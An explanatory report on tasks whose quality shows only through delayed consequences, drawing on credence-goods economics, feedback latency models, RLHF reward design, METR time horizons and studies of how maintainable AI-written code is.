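# Tasks whose quality is revealed only by delayed consequences

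## Work that cannot be judged when it is finished

Some work cannot be judged on delivery, which is when people usually judge it. Good and bad versions look alike at that point, and the difference shows only later, when somebody builds on the work, lives with it or acts on it. Computer code is convenient for studying this, since researchers can take two versions of the same program and track what happens to each.

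Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the bodies of some functions in existing programs and had a coding agent (an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself) write replacements. In the paper's opening example, the function dealt with a heartbeat, the regular signal by which a running program shows that it is still working. The human version stored the latest heartbeat whenever no error had occurred, while the agent's version returned without storing anything. Both versions passed the tests that applied at that stage. The next change to the program worked when built on the human version, but when built on the agent's version, the program returned an empty heartbeat date and failed its test.

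There was nothing wrong with the first round of tests. Tests check only behaviour that somebody thought to write down, and evidently nobody had yet written one that depended on the stored date. A very careful reader might still have caught the omission. The researchers could expose the fault at once because they took the "next change" from an existing collection of programming problems. On a live project, testing would not reveal it until somebody needed the heartbeat.

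A *delayed-quality task* is one whose quality a competent judge cannot assess well at completion but later consequences reveal. An *immediate evaluation* is a judgement of work made at or near completion, before anyone has seen its consequences. Examples include test runs, code reviews and the star ratings customers leave on their way out.

The word "competent" excludes cases where the judge lacks training. If any competent electrician can see that the wiring is bad, its quality is not delayed, even if the householder can't tell. The word "well" makes delayed quality a matter of degree. An immediate evaluation usually provides some information, and better instruments can provide more. A surveyor with a damp meter, for example, can find in a minute what would otherwise appear as mould two winters later. The length of the wait depends on how sure one wants to be, so a usable measure of feedback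 latency (the time until the available evidence distinguishes good work from bad) has to include a stated level of confidence.

### Hidden quality and personal taste

Judges also disagree about work because they want different things, which has nothing to do with time. Economists who study product trials have had to separate these differences in preference from quality. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2019), in *Free Product Trials*, point out that a trial lets buyers learn both how good the product is and their "match value", meaning how well it suits each of them. In their model, a rise in perceived quality shifts demand upward. Learning about match instead rotates demand, because buyers who find that the product suits them will pay more than before and those who find that it does not will pay less.

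The same idea gives a rough test for work. The quality was hidden if later evidence would move all well-informed judges in the same direction. If the evidence would drive them further apart, they were learning about their own preferences. For example, nobody can tell on the day the decorator leaves whether the paint will peel, but that is not a matter of taste in the way that the choice of green for the wall is.

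Whether something is a matter of taste or of quality does not determine how soon people can judge it. People can be unsure of their own tastes. Matthews and Persico (2007), in *Information Acquisition and Refunds for Returns*, call this uncertainty about "personal fit" and note that a consumer can often resolve it quickly by having the good for a trial period. By contrast, in the market that Chen, Li and Zhang (2019) model in *A Search Model of Experience Goods*, buyers can learn about the different varieties by shopping around but cannot observe quality before they buy.

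Two reviewers may disagree about a finished piece of work because they like different styles, and waiting will not settle that disagreement. Or they may disagree because one expects the design to hold up and the other expects trouble, in which case later results can show who was right. A low score on the review form could reflect either a dislike of the style or a prediction of trouble, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

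### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose qualities a buyer can determine before paying, from experience goods, whose qualities the buyer learns only after purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because the buyer has to inspect them but needs to do nothing more. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer finds out what it is like by drinking it. Petrol is an ordinary good, which requires neither inspection nor trial because everyone knows what it is and where to get it.

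Three years after Nelson's work, *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a class of qualities that buyers learn little about even by using the product. It described "credence qualities which are expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014, *Credence Services*). Credence means belief, and buyers have to take the quality of a credence good largely on trust.

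Lantzy and colleagues use the example of a restaurant meal, which has attributes of every class. The diner can read the price beforehand and learn the taste by eating, but cannot verify, even afterward, that the ingredients were organic. The classes therefore describe attributes better than whole products. A product gets its label from whichever attribute matters most to the buyer.

Repairs are the standard example of a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the difficulty to customers not knowing what quality of service they need. If a garage replaces a car's entire engine when the motor needed only an adjustment, the customer can see that the car runs again but can't tell whether a far smaller job would have done as well. A garage can also charge for a part it never replaced, which is why people advise each other to ask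 for the old part back.

The same survey of the field cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This fits the idea that patients who can check a diagnosis get different treatment from patients who cannot. It does not prove that surgeons exploit ignorant patients, because physicians' families may differ from other people in health or in willingness to have surgery.

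Credence goods differ from delayed-quality work in that someone often knows the quality of a credence good when the work is finished. A mechanic who sells an unnecessary repair knows that the engine was sound, and a customer with the same training could have worked it out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that where customers can make the diagnosis themselves, there may be no credence problem. In delayed-quality work, the person who did the job often doesn't know how good it is either. An investment adviser can be honest and still have no idea whether a recommendation was good. A check like asking the mechanic to show the old part doesn't help in that case, because the adviser isn't hiding anything.

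Delayed-quality tasks most closely resemble experience goods, because their quality is revealed through use, but only after a delay. A buyer can judge wine in an evening, but may not notice that milk has been watered down until trying to make yoghurt from it, and a pension plan can take thirty years to judge. The longer the delay, the harder the work is to judge, because someone must still be keeping records and be able to connect what happened with what was done.

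That second condition is often the harder one to meet. A patient who recovers after treatment cannot see how the illness would have gone with a different treatment or with none. When an outcome happens only once and has many causes, or when nobody has recorded who did what, a delayed-quality task becomes very like a credence good, and waiting longer will not reveal its quality. Good records can sometimes make such work possible to judge. A hospital that follows thousands of comparable patients may learn whether a treatment helped, which a doctor with one patient may never find out.

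People still evaluate such work as soon as it is finished. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews from the Washington, DC area, comparing doctors and mechanics with hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. Reviews of the doctors and mechanics contained more about qualities that customers cannot check, and more unsupported claims. A patient can report that the doctor arrived three minutes early but cannot check whether the doctor's knowledge is up to date, yet patients give opinions on that too. In a follow-up experiment, readers found claims about uncheckable qualities less credible than claims about things customers can experience. The sample is small and the work is presented as research in progress, but the finding is relevant to any organisation that collects ratings, because people who are asked for an opinion will generally give one even when they have no basis for it.

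### How AI models learn from feedback

Ratings are also one of the main inputs developers use to make AI models. A language model first learns to imitate a very large body of human writing. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each output receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely, so the result depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

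In the general theory, the learner tries to make the expected total of its rewards as large as possible. Over a task of T steps the total is

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where each r is the reward received at one step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as the maximisation of such a sum, a conjecture that forms the subject of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

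Delay alone does not prevent reinforcement learning, because the total reward includes the later steps. A chess program may receive nothing for forty moves and then a single point for winning. Programs can learn a value function, which estimates from a position in the middle of a game how much reward is still to come. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit one technique of this kind, temporal difference learning, with the breakthrough to superhuman backgammon. But a game between programs is over quickly and another can start at once, so even a delay of many moves takes little time. In a doctor's surgery, the effects of a single piece of advice may take years to appear.

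In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two or more of a model's answers to the same question and picks the best one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Silver and Sutton object that people judge these answers "in absence of their consequences". They give the example of a cake, which an expert can judge by reading the recipe, or somebody can judge by eating it and reporting whether it was tasty. This form of RLHF rewards the recipe that the expert approved.

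Silver and Sutton note that RLHF does without a value function because a human expert's judgment replaces the machine's estimate. The rater has to predict how things will turn out, so a rating of delayed-quality work is a forecast, but training uses it as if it were an observed result. This does little harm where raters forecast well, and Silver and Sutton call the method "incredibly effective". They object that it limits the model, which cannot discover a better strategy if the raters fail to appreciate it.

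A program can supply the reward for some work. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. Coding agents learn in a similar way, by running the code they write and observing what happens. An automatic check is cheap and fast, and a confident tone does not sway it as it might sway a human rater. But it still evaluates the work immediately, and how much it can establish about quality depends on the kind of work. The validity of a formal proof will not change later, but a set of tests covers only the behaviours that somebody put into it. If the first tests on the heartbeat function had supplied the reward, both versions would have earned the full reward.

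Silver and Sutton want developers to rely much more on measured effects, which they call grounded rewards, and they expect "no shortage" of them. Their examples include error rates, likes, exam results, resting heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. A like arrives within seconds and an exam result at the end of a term, but it may never be possible to trace a change in carbon dioxide levels to one decision. Even if such signals are plentiful, few of them may arrive during the weeks or months in which a developer is training a model.

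Delay matters for AI in particular because a developer can train a model only on signals that exist at training time. An outcome that will be known in three years cannot shape a model released this spring, so the developer must either do without it or use an earlier substitute, such as a rating or a test result. This problem arises in teaching, research, strategic decisions, projects that stretch over many sessions, software that other people will have to change, and financial, medical and personal advice.

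## Feedback latency, task length and verifiability

A developer who hopes to train a model on real outcomes needs to know how long those outcomes take to appear, as does anyone deciding when to review or pay for a piece of work. They can express the confidence they require as an error rate.

Suppose a piece of work is either good or bad, with even odds beforehand. A judge looks at all the evidence that has come in by time t after completion and picks the verdict it favours. Let e(t) be the probability that this verdict is wrong. Without any evidence e is one half, because the judge can do no better than toss a coin. The feedback latency at error rate ε is

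L(ε) = the earliest t at which e(t) ≤ ε

If an inspection on the day of completion reduces the error to ε, the latency is zero and quality can be judged without delay at that standard. If the error never falls that low, the latency is infinite.

A judge's error cannot rise as time passes, because the judge can always ignore evidence that doesn't help. Inderst and Opp (2019) build a theory of contracts on this fact in *Only Time Will Tell*. They track the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence so far if the worker took one action, divided by its probability if the worker took another. The whole record up to year eight includes the record up to year one, so it is at least as informative, provided somebody has kept it. This is true even though a late signal may be noisier than an early one. A share price in year eight, for example, reflects a great deal that has nothing to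 do with a decision in year one.

### Arrival delay and accumulation delay

Suppose a nursery wants to know whether a new rootstock makes its apple trees crop better. The trees bear nothing for the first four years. Those years are the *arrival delay*, the part of feedback latency spent waiting for the first relevant signal. After that, a tree on a good rootstock has a good crop in 60% of years and a tree on a bad one in 50%. To be wrong no more than one time in twenty, the nursery needs to see about 270 crops. With a single tree, that would take more than 250 years, nearly all of it *accumulation delay*, the time spent gathering enough noisy signals to reach a conclusion. If the good rootstock gave a good crop in 90% of years, about a dozen crops would be enough.

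The nursery can shorten the accumulation delay by planting more trees. With 270 trees, a single harvest might provide enough evidence, but planting more won't make that harvest come sooner. The trees also have to provide independent evidence, and 270 trees on one hillside all suffer the same late frost. Inderst and Opp raise the same problem with a loan officer whose loans default together in a bad economy. A thousand such loans may provide little more evidence about the officer's judgement than a few dozen would.

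Sometimes the first signal comes at a random time. Inderst and Opp mention a bank's risk management, which gets a real test only in a crisis. If crises occur at random, once every ten years on average, and always expose bad risk management, then e(t) = ½ × exp(−t/10), and the error falls to 5% only after 23 years. All of that is arrival delay, though a particular bank may face a crisis next month.

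Waiting can also reduce the error only so far when the effects of the work fade. In another of Inderst and Opp's examples, the worker's action shifts a noisy running total, but by less and less over time. Suppose good work initially improves the yearly result by as much as the typical yearly noise, and this advantage shrinks by a tenth each year. The error then never falls below about 14%, however long the judge waits. Such work therefore has a finite latency if the judge accepts a 20% error rate, but no wait is long enough to reach 5%.

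### Eight combinations

People often confuse feedback latency with task length and verifiability. *Task length* is how long the work takes, usually measured as the time a skilled person needs. *Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can check the result once the necessary evidence exists. Latency includes only the time spent waiting for that evidence. Time spent examining it afterward counts against verifiability.

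Each property can vary independently of the others. In the table, short work takes less than a day and long work takes months or more. A short wait lasts days at most, and a long one lasts years.

| Length of the work | Checking, once the evidence exists | Wait for the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Easy | Short | Solving a sudoku |
| Short | Easy | Long | Grafting an apple variety, which anyone can recognise from the first fruit |
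| Short | Hard | Short | Writing a page of unsourced claims about a medieval town |
| Short | Hard | Long | Prescribing a drug to prevent strokes |
| Long | Easy | Short | Writing a long proof for a machine to check |
| Long | Easy | Long | Building a space probe that reaches its planet in nine years |
| Long | Hard | Short | Making an inventory of a large museum's stores |
| Long | Hard | Long | Reforming a national school curriculum |

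A doctor can write a prescription in a few minutes, but learning whether drugs of that kind prevent strokes takes years and the records of many patients. A checking program can accept or reject a formal proof almost at once, even though writing the proof out in full detail may take months. The program checks only whether the proof is valid. Whether other mathematicians will find the theorem useful is a separate quality of the work, with its own feedback latency.

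A plumber seals a joint on a buried pipe and guarantees it for ten years. On the definitions used here, the quality of the joint is highly verifiable, with a latency of ten years, although many people would call it unverifiable today, and for a developer releasing a model this spring it effectively is. Separating latency from verifiability matters because the remedies differ. A conventional mathematical proof might take its referees two years to read, but all the evidence about it is on the page from the first day. More referees or a formal version would shorten that wait, but hiring more inspectors would not shorten the wait to learn whether the joint holds.

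A rough test is whether unlimited expert attention could establish how good the work is on the day it is finished. It could for the museum inventory, but only if the experts did the inventory again. The heartbeat function described earlier is less clear-cut, because a reader who spotted the omission would also have had to guess what the next programmer would need, and there was no evidence of that yet. Much software is probably similar, in that better checking catches some of the faults and only later use exposes the rest.

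### Time horizons measure task length

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need to do the task. Agents usually finish several times faster.

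Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the measurement works. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and attached to each an automatic function that scores the result. Engineers attempted the tasks against the clock, typically four to a task, and METR combined their successful times into one figure by taking the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks that was impossible or gave no valid figure, and METR used an expert's value instead. For each agent METR then fitted a curve relating the probability of success p to the human time t:

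ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Setting p to one half makes the left side zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough for the model to fail. Two months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

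METR responded with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, the models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's own staff judged the designs and found none useful.

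Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

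The scoring function sets a more basic limit on what the time horizon can show about delayed quality. Each of the 228 tasks is scored as soon as the agent stops work, so the scale covers only the rows of the table where checking is easy and the wait is short. A model with a 12-hour horizon can do many 12-hour jobs of that sort, but this does not show how well it does a job whose faults take a year to surface, even if the job takes only ten minutes. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people score their output as a whole.

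Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks, and compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores from a different index into METR's units, which may account for part of the gap. Real work also differs from test tasks in how messy it is and how much background it requires. The comparison is good evidence that horizons measured on one kind of work do not apply to another, but it cannot isolate the effect of delay.

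### Verifiability as a guide to what AI can learn

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes many attempts to solve but only a glance to check. Other tasks, such as writing the page of unsourced claims in the table, take longer to check than to do. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises Wei's "law" as the claim that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do everything that is both solvable and easy to verify.

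Wei lists five conditions for easy verification: answers are objectively right or wrong, checking one takes seconds, a checker can handle many at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank answers by how good they are instead of only passing or failing them.

Those conditions combine properties that the table separates. A task can fail the second condition because checking is laborious or because the evidence doesn't exist yet, and Wei's example of a scientific hypothesis that takes years to test may involve both. The fourth condition concerns noise, which also causes accumulation delay. Combining these properties makes sense for forecasting what developers can train models to do this year, since failing any one condition is enough to cause trouble, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about a failure. Wei points out that preparation, such as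 writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a task more verifiable. That works when somebody already knows what a good answer looks like, which isn't the case for much of the work whose quality is revealed late.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, offered a shorter list in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. His criterion is how far an AI can "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can reward each one.

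A task with long latency can still meet the first and last of these criteria. A sensor on the buried pipe could report a leak automatically, and the plumber can always seal another joint. But long latency reduces efficiency, because a learner who waits ten years for each result gets few rounds of practice, even with thousands of pipes in the ground at once. Work whose outcome happens only once, such as a merger or a war, fails a different criterion because nobody can reset it. Karpathy's list separates these cases better than Wei's does. However, "efficient" still covers both slow attempts and slow feedback, so a week-long programming job can fail it because the work takes a long time, and a prescription can fail it because the results do.

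### Jaques and the time-span of discretion

Long before language models, the management theorist Elliott Jaques tried to measure all jobs by a length of time. Jaques was a consultant at Glacier, a British maker of metal parts, which had recurring pay disputes. According to strategy+business' *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, three shop stewards suggested that the difference between jobs lay in time. Pay periods at Glacier ranged from an hour for factory hands to a year for executives. Jaques developed this idea into the *time-span of discretion*.

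*Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) explains why Jaques used time to measure discretion. A manager prescribes part of every job and leaves the rest to the worker's discretion. A foreman who sends a junior operator to buy a wrench can specify the size, make, price range and even the route to the shop, but each instruction removes a choice only if somebody can objectively check whether the operator followed it. Nobody can measure the remaining discretion directly, so Jaques measured how long a supervisor leaves the worker alone before stepping in or checking. In practice, an analyst looks for the longest assignment in a role, based on each task's explicit or implicit deadline. A purchasing manager might need three months to finalise a contract, and a marketing vice-president two years to plan and launch a new soap.

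Jaques later sorted jobs into strata by time-span and assigned each stratum a level of "felt-fair" pay, meaning the pay that people in confidential interviews thought a job deserved.

| Stratum | Typical role | Time-span | Felt-fair pay (Stratum I = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Shop-floor operator, sales clerk | 1 day to 3 months | 1 |
| II | First-line manager | 3 months to 1 year | 1.5 |
| III | Department head | 1 to 2 years | 3 |
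| IV | Plant manager | 2 to 5 years | 6 |
| V | Head of a large business unit | 5 to 10 years | 12 |
| VI | Chief executive, 20,000 staff | 10 to 20 years | 24 |
| VII | Chief executive of most Fortune 500 companies | 20 to 50 years | 48 |
| VIII | Chief executive of a giant corporation | 50 to 100 years | 96 |

Laner and colleagues tried time-span measurement in several factories around San Francisco and were fairly sympathetic to it. Time-span is measured in hours, days and other units that mean the same to everybody, and the procedure requires no ratings, though somebody still has to decide what to measure. The researchers regarded the central assumption, that discretion is proportional to freedom from supervision, as only a working hypothesis. The supporting evidence was that time-spans lengthen with rank, and that people in different jobs with similar time-spans name similar sums as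 fair pay. Both findings would also appear if time-span were a by-product of seniority.

Harsher critics called Jaques rigid, mechanistic and even a fascist, partly because the theory holds that each person's capacity to handle long assignments is more or less innate. An association of pay specialists blackballed the theory, and by the time of the strategy+business profile, when Jaques was 83, no organisation had put it fully into practice. The top of the scale is also open to doubt, because nobody can tell whether a chief executive was correctly rated at a hundred-year time-span until long after the executive has died.

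Time-span is still the existing measure most closely related to feedback latency. Laner and colleagues observe that in managerial, scientific and technical jobs "quality cannot be assessed on short-term criteria", and a sensible manager will schedule a review for when there are results to see. But a time-span describes a role and its deadlines. The soap launch is a single two-year assignment that includes both the planning and some of the waiting, so its time-span doesn't separate task length from latency. When an assignment ends long before its effects appear, time-span doesn't capture the delay at all. For example, a police officer in Stratum I deals with a frightened teenager in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn whether the officer handled it well.

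### Early signals that favour the worse work

An *inverted signal* is an early sign that on average favours the worse work, which makes it more misleading than weak evidence. For example, a factory manager who skips maintenance avoids stopping the machines, and so outproduces a more careful colleague for the first few years.

Inderst and Opp give a compact model of this. In each period the work either succeeds or fails. Careless work succeeds with probability 1/2 every time. Careful work succeeds in period t with probability 1 − rᵗ, where r is a number between 1/2 and 1, so it starts badly and keeps improving. Careful work is the less likely to succeed for as long as

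1 − rᵗ < 1/2, which means rᵗ > 1/2, which means t < −ln 2 / ln r

For r = 0.9 the crossover comes at about 6.6 periods, so a success in any of the first six periods is evidence that the work was careless. Careful work succeeds 10% of the time in the first period, 27% in the third, 47% in the sixth, 52% in the seventh and 88% in the twentieth.

A judge who knows all this but sees only the first period calls a failure careful and a success careless. If the two are equally likely beforehand, this judge is wrong 30% of the time. A second judge, who assumes that success means quality, reaches the opposite verdict from the same evidence and is wrong 70% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The signal is informative when there is a gap between the two success rates, whichever is higher, but a judge has to know which is higher to use it. Around the crossover, where the rates are nearly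 equal, the signal is of little use to either judge.

More data of the same kind makes the second judge worse. If this judge compares one careful and one careless worker over six periods and favors whoever has more successes, the judge chooses the careless worker 67% of the time and the careful one 15%, with ties in the other 18%. The problem continues after the crossover because the careless worker has built up a lead. On average, the careful worker's running total does not overtake the careless worker's until period 14, more than twice as long as the signal takes to reverse.

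The definition of latency at the start of this section assumed a judge who reads the evidence correctly. For that judge, an inverted signal shortens the wait, like any other information. Inderst and Opp make the same assumption about the employer when they use the model to work out how long to defer a worker's pay. In practice, people learn that a signal is inverted by following earlier cases to the end, so with a new kind of work nobody may know this yet. Even an employer who knows the signal is inverted can't just reward early failure, because any worker can fail on purpose. A judge who has the sign wrong will not discover the mistake from the first six periods of results, because those results don't show which of the two workers was careful.

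## Software that works now but is hard to change later

Programmers can often finish sooner by taking a shortcut that makes the program harder to change later. They might copy a block of code instead of reusing it, or build the same assumption into twenty places instead of one. They call the result *technical debt*. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition in which such choices are "expedient in the short term" but make future changes more costly or impossible. These shortcuts reduce *maintainability*, which is how effectively and efficiently people can modify a program to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new requirements. Because shortcuts save time, fast delivery can be a sign of poor maintainability.

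Tests check only what a program does, so two programs that behave alike pass the same tests even if one is harder to change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning through one new function, which prints to the error stream (the channel programs use for reporting problems). When a warning ran to several lines, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest to the error stream directly. The user sees the same message either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the error stream.

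If nobody ever touches the code again, its technical debt has no consequences. Evidence about maintainability arrives only when somebody next has to change the code or build on it, which could be in a week or in ten years. Researchers can shorten this delay by requiring the next change immediately.

### The CodeThread experiments

Patel and colleagues, whose heartbeat function appeared at the start of this report, call their method for doing this CodeThread. They begin with an existing benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing AI. Each problem contains a real program, a written request for a change, the change that human developers made in response, and tests that check whether an attempt succeeds. The researchers turn each problem into two dependent steps:

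1. As in the heartbeat example, a coding agent replaces some deleted function bodies. It has the functions' names and inputs, and a description of the missing behaviour that an AI model has written.
2. An agent then attempts the original request, starting either from the program with the agent's replacements or from the program as humans wrote it.

The researchers kept a set of replacements only if it passed every test that the original program passed and still failed the tests for the requested change. Without the second requirement, some agents would have started the second step with part of the requested change already done. The agent, the request and the tests are the same in the human-then-agent and agent-then-agent conditions, so a consistent difference in success has to come from the code the agent inherits.

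Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 suitable problems from four benchmarks and tested four models. Each model's replacements passed the filter on a different set of problems, so the main comparison covers only the 406 problems on which all four models' replacements passed. The table gives the percentage of second steps that succeeded on human code, then the percentage on agent code.

| Benchmark (shared problems) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
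|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (99) | 71.7 → 66.7 | 62.6 → 61.6 | 65.7 → 62.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 50.0 | 62.5 → 59.4 | 65.6 → 62.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | 46.3 → 38.6 | 39.0 → 39.8 | 45.2 → 32.0 | 43.6 → 36.7 |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 43.8 | 62.5 → 56.2 | 56.2 → 56.2 |

Success fell in twelve of the sixteen comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest fall, 13.1 points, on SWE-Bench Pro, where the code changes are longer and often involve several files. Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench amounts to only one problem, as does each difference on SWE-Bench Multilingual.

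The average fall across the four models was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), about 6 for adding features and about 4 for fixing bugs. But on refactoring, GLM 4.7 lost 15.7 points while GPT-5 gained 2.9.

The full results for all the models, including problems that not all of them shared, cover about 2,500 pairs of runs. The outcomes differed in 454 pairs, and in 64.3% of those, the run that built on human code was the one that succeeded. Building on agent code therefore led to about 130 fewer successes, or five per hundred attempts. GLM 4.7 accounts for nearly half of that loss and GPT-5 for almost none.

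Chance must explain many of the 454 disagreements. The researchers ran each condition only once per problem, and an agent that attempts the same problem twice may succeed once and fail once. But chance alone should split the disagreements roughly evenly, and the actual split was 292 to 162.

The human code also had two advantages that have little to do with how easy it is to change. Its developers knew what they wanted the functions to do, while the agents had to reconstruct those functions from a description. A human programmer working from the same description might have made similar omissions. The tests for the second step came from the original project, so they check for the behaviour its developers chose.

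### Complexity and small changes in behaviour

Engineers often use automatic measures of code to estimate how hard it will be to maintain. Patel and colleagues tried four: the number of separate paths through a function, the depth of nested conditions, the number of executable lines, and a measure of volume that counts operators and the values they act on. Where versions had different outcomes, none of these measures, taken from the first-step code, predicted which version would succeed. The measures were clearly not very useful as predictors, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

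Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were a better predictor. When the agent's first-step code contained such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a 60% chance to 73%, for example. An AI model labelled the changes. In a human check of 50 labels, 48 matched on whether the change was of this kind, and a second AI judge produced a similar result.

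In one of the paper's examples, from a C program, the human version of a function returned zero when an operation failed, which signaled the failure to the rest of the program. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. In another example, the agent added a "disabled" property to an option in a web interface, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The agent did the same with a new option in the second step, and all nine tests failed.

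These are faults in what the program does, and a thorough enough set of tests could have caught them in the first step. The split warning message, by contrast, caused no wrong behaviour for tests to catch. CodeThread seems to measure a mixture of technical debt and ordinary mistakes that the first tests missed. Both cause trouble when a team makes the next change, but better tests would help only with the mistakes.

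These mistakes explain only part of the harm. In 262 of the cases where only the human version succeeded, the agent's first-step code differed from the human code in more than style. An AI judge traced the later failure to that difference in 54 of them, about a fifth. In about three quarters, the failure had another cause, which the researchers have not identified.

The experiment also stops after two steps. The differences usually survived the second step unchanged, so they might accumulate over a longer series, but CodeThread cannot show whether they do. Other benchmarks follow longer chains of changes. No human developers attempted the second step, and code that causes an agent to make mistakes might be easy for a person to work with, or the reverse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may leave fewer such faults or work around them better.

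### Checking the structure directly

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for bad structure in the code itself. It uses 21 small C++ projects, each with a request that a programmer could satisfy either cleanly or by a tempting shortcut. To pass, an attempt must satisfy hidden tests of its behaviour and a hidden program that checks for signs of the shortcut.

One project has a function that adds two numbers. Over three steps, the AI has to make it work for several types of number. Of the 23 configurations, each a model with or without an agent's tools, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. All the copies added correctly, but a single general definition would have covered every type, including ones nobody had asked for yet.

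The average configuration solved 36.2% of the projects, and the best solved 57.1%. Agents did better (45.0%) than models answering directly (28.2%). Success was much lower on projects with a series of requests (20.6%) than on those with a single request (53.5%). The AI systems did worst at keeping parts of a program from depending on each other unnecessarily (4.3%).

Zhu and colleagues report that in 64 of the 483 attempts (13.3%), the code passed all the behaviour tests but failed the structural check. About 239 attempts passed the behaviour tests, so more than a quarter of the working code had a structural fault, which is the relevant figure for a reviewer looking at code that has already passed its tests.

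The claim that these faults would cause trouble later rests partly on the researchers' judgement. Four one-line functions are easy to read, and the general definition would also accept pieces of text, which C++ "adds" by joining them. A programmer could reasonably prefer the four copies if nobody was likely to need a fifth type. CodeThread found no link between standard complexity measures and later success, which is another reason for caution, though it may apply less to Zhu and colleagues' checks because each was tailored to one project. Their series of requests come closer to measuring how hard the software is to change, since the AI has to build on its own earlier design.

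### A trial with human developers

Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI help is harder for other people to extend. In their experiment, which began in late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 new developers each received one of the finished versions at random and extended it without AI. About 95% of participants across the two phases were professional developers.

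The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. A gap this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. Code quality scores and test coverage were almost identical between the two groups.

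This result deserves considerable weight because the researchers used random assignment and measured people doing the later work. It makes a large harm from that kind of assistance unlikely, at least on small programs, but it is much less informative about moderate harms. The researchers had wanted 128 developers for the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Completion times also ranged from under half an hour to 13 hours, mostly for reasons such as unfamiliarity with Java or different ideas of when the job was finished. With that much variation, the accumulation delay is long even when the next change is made immediately.

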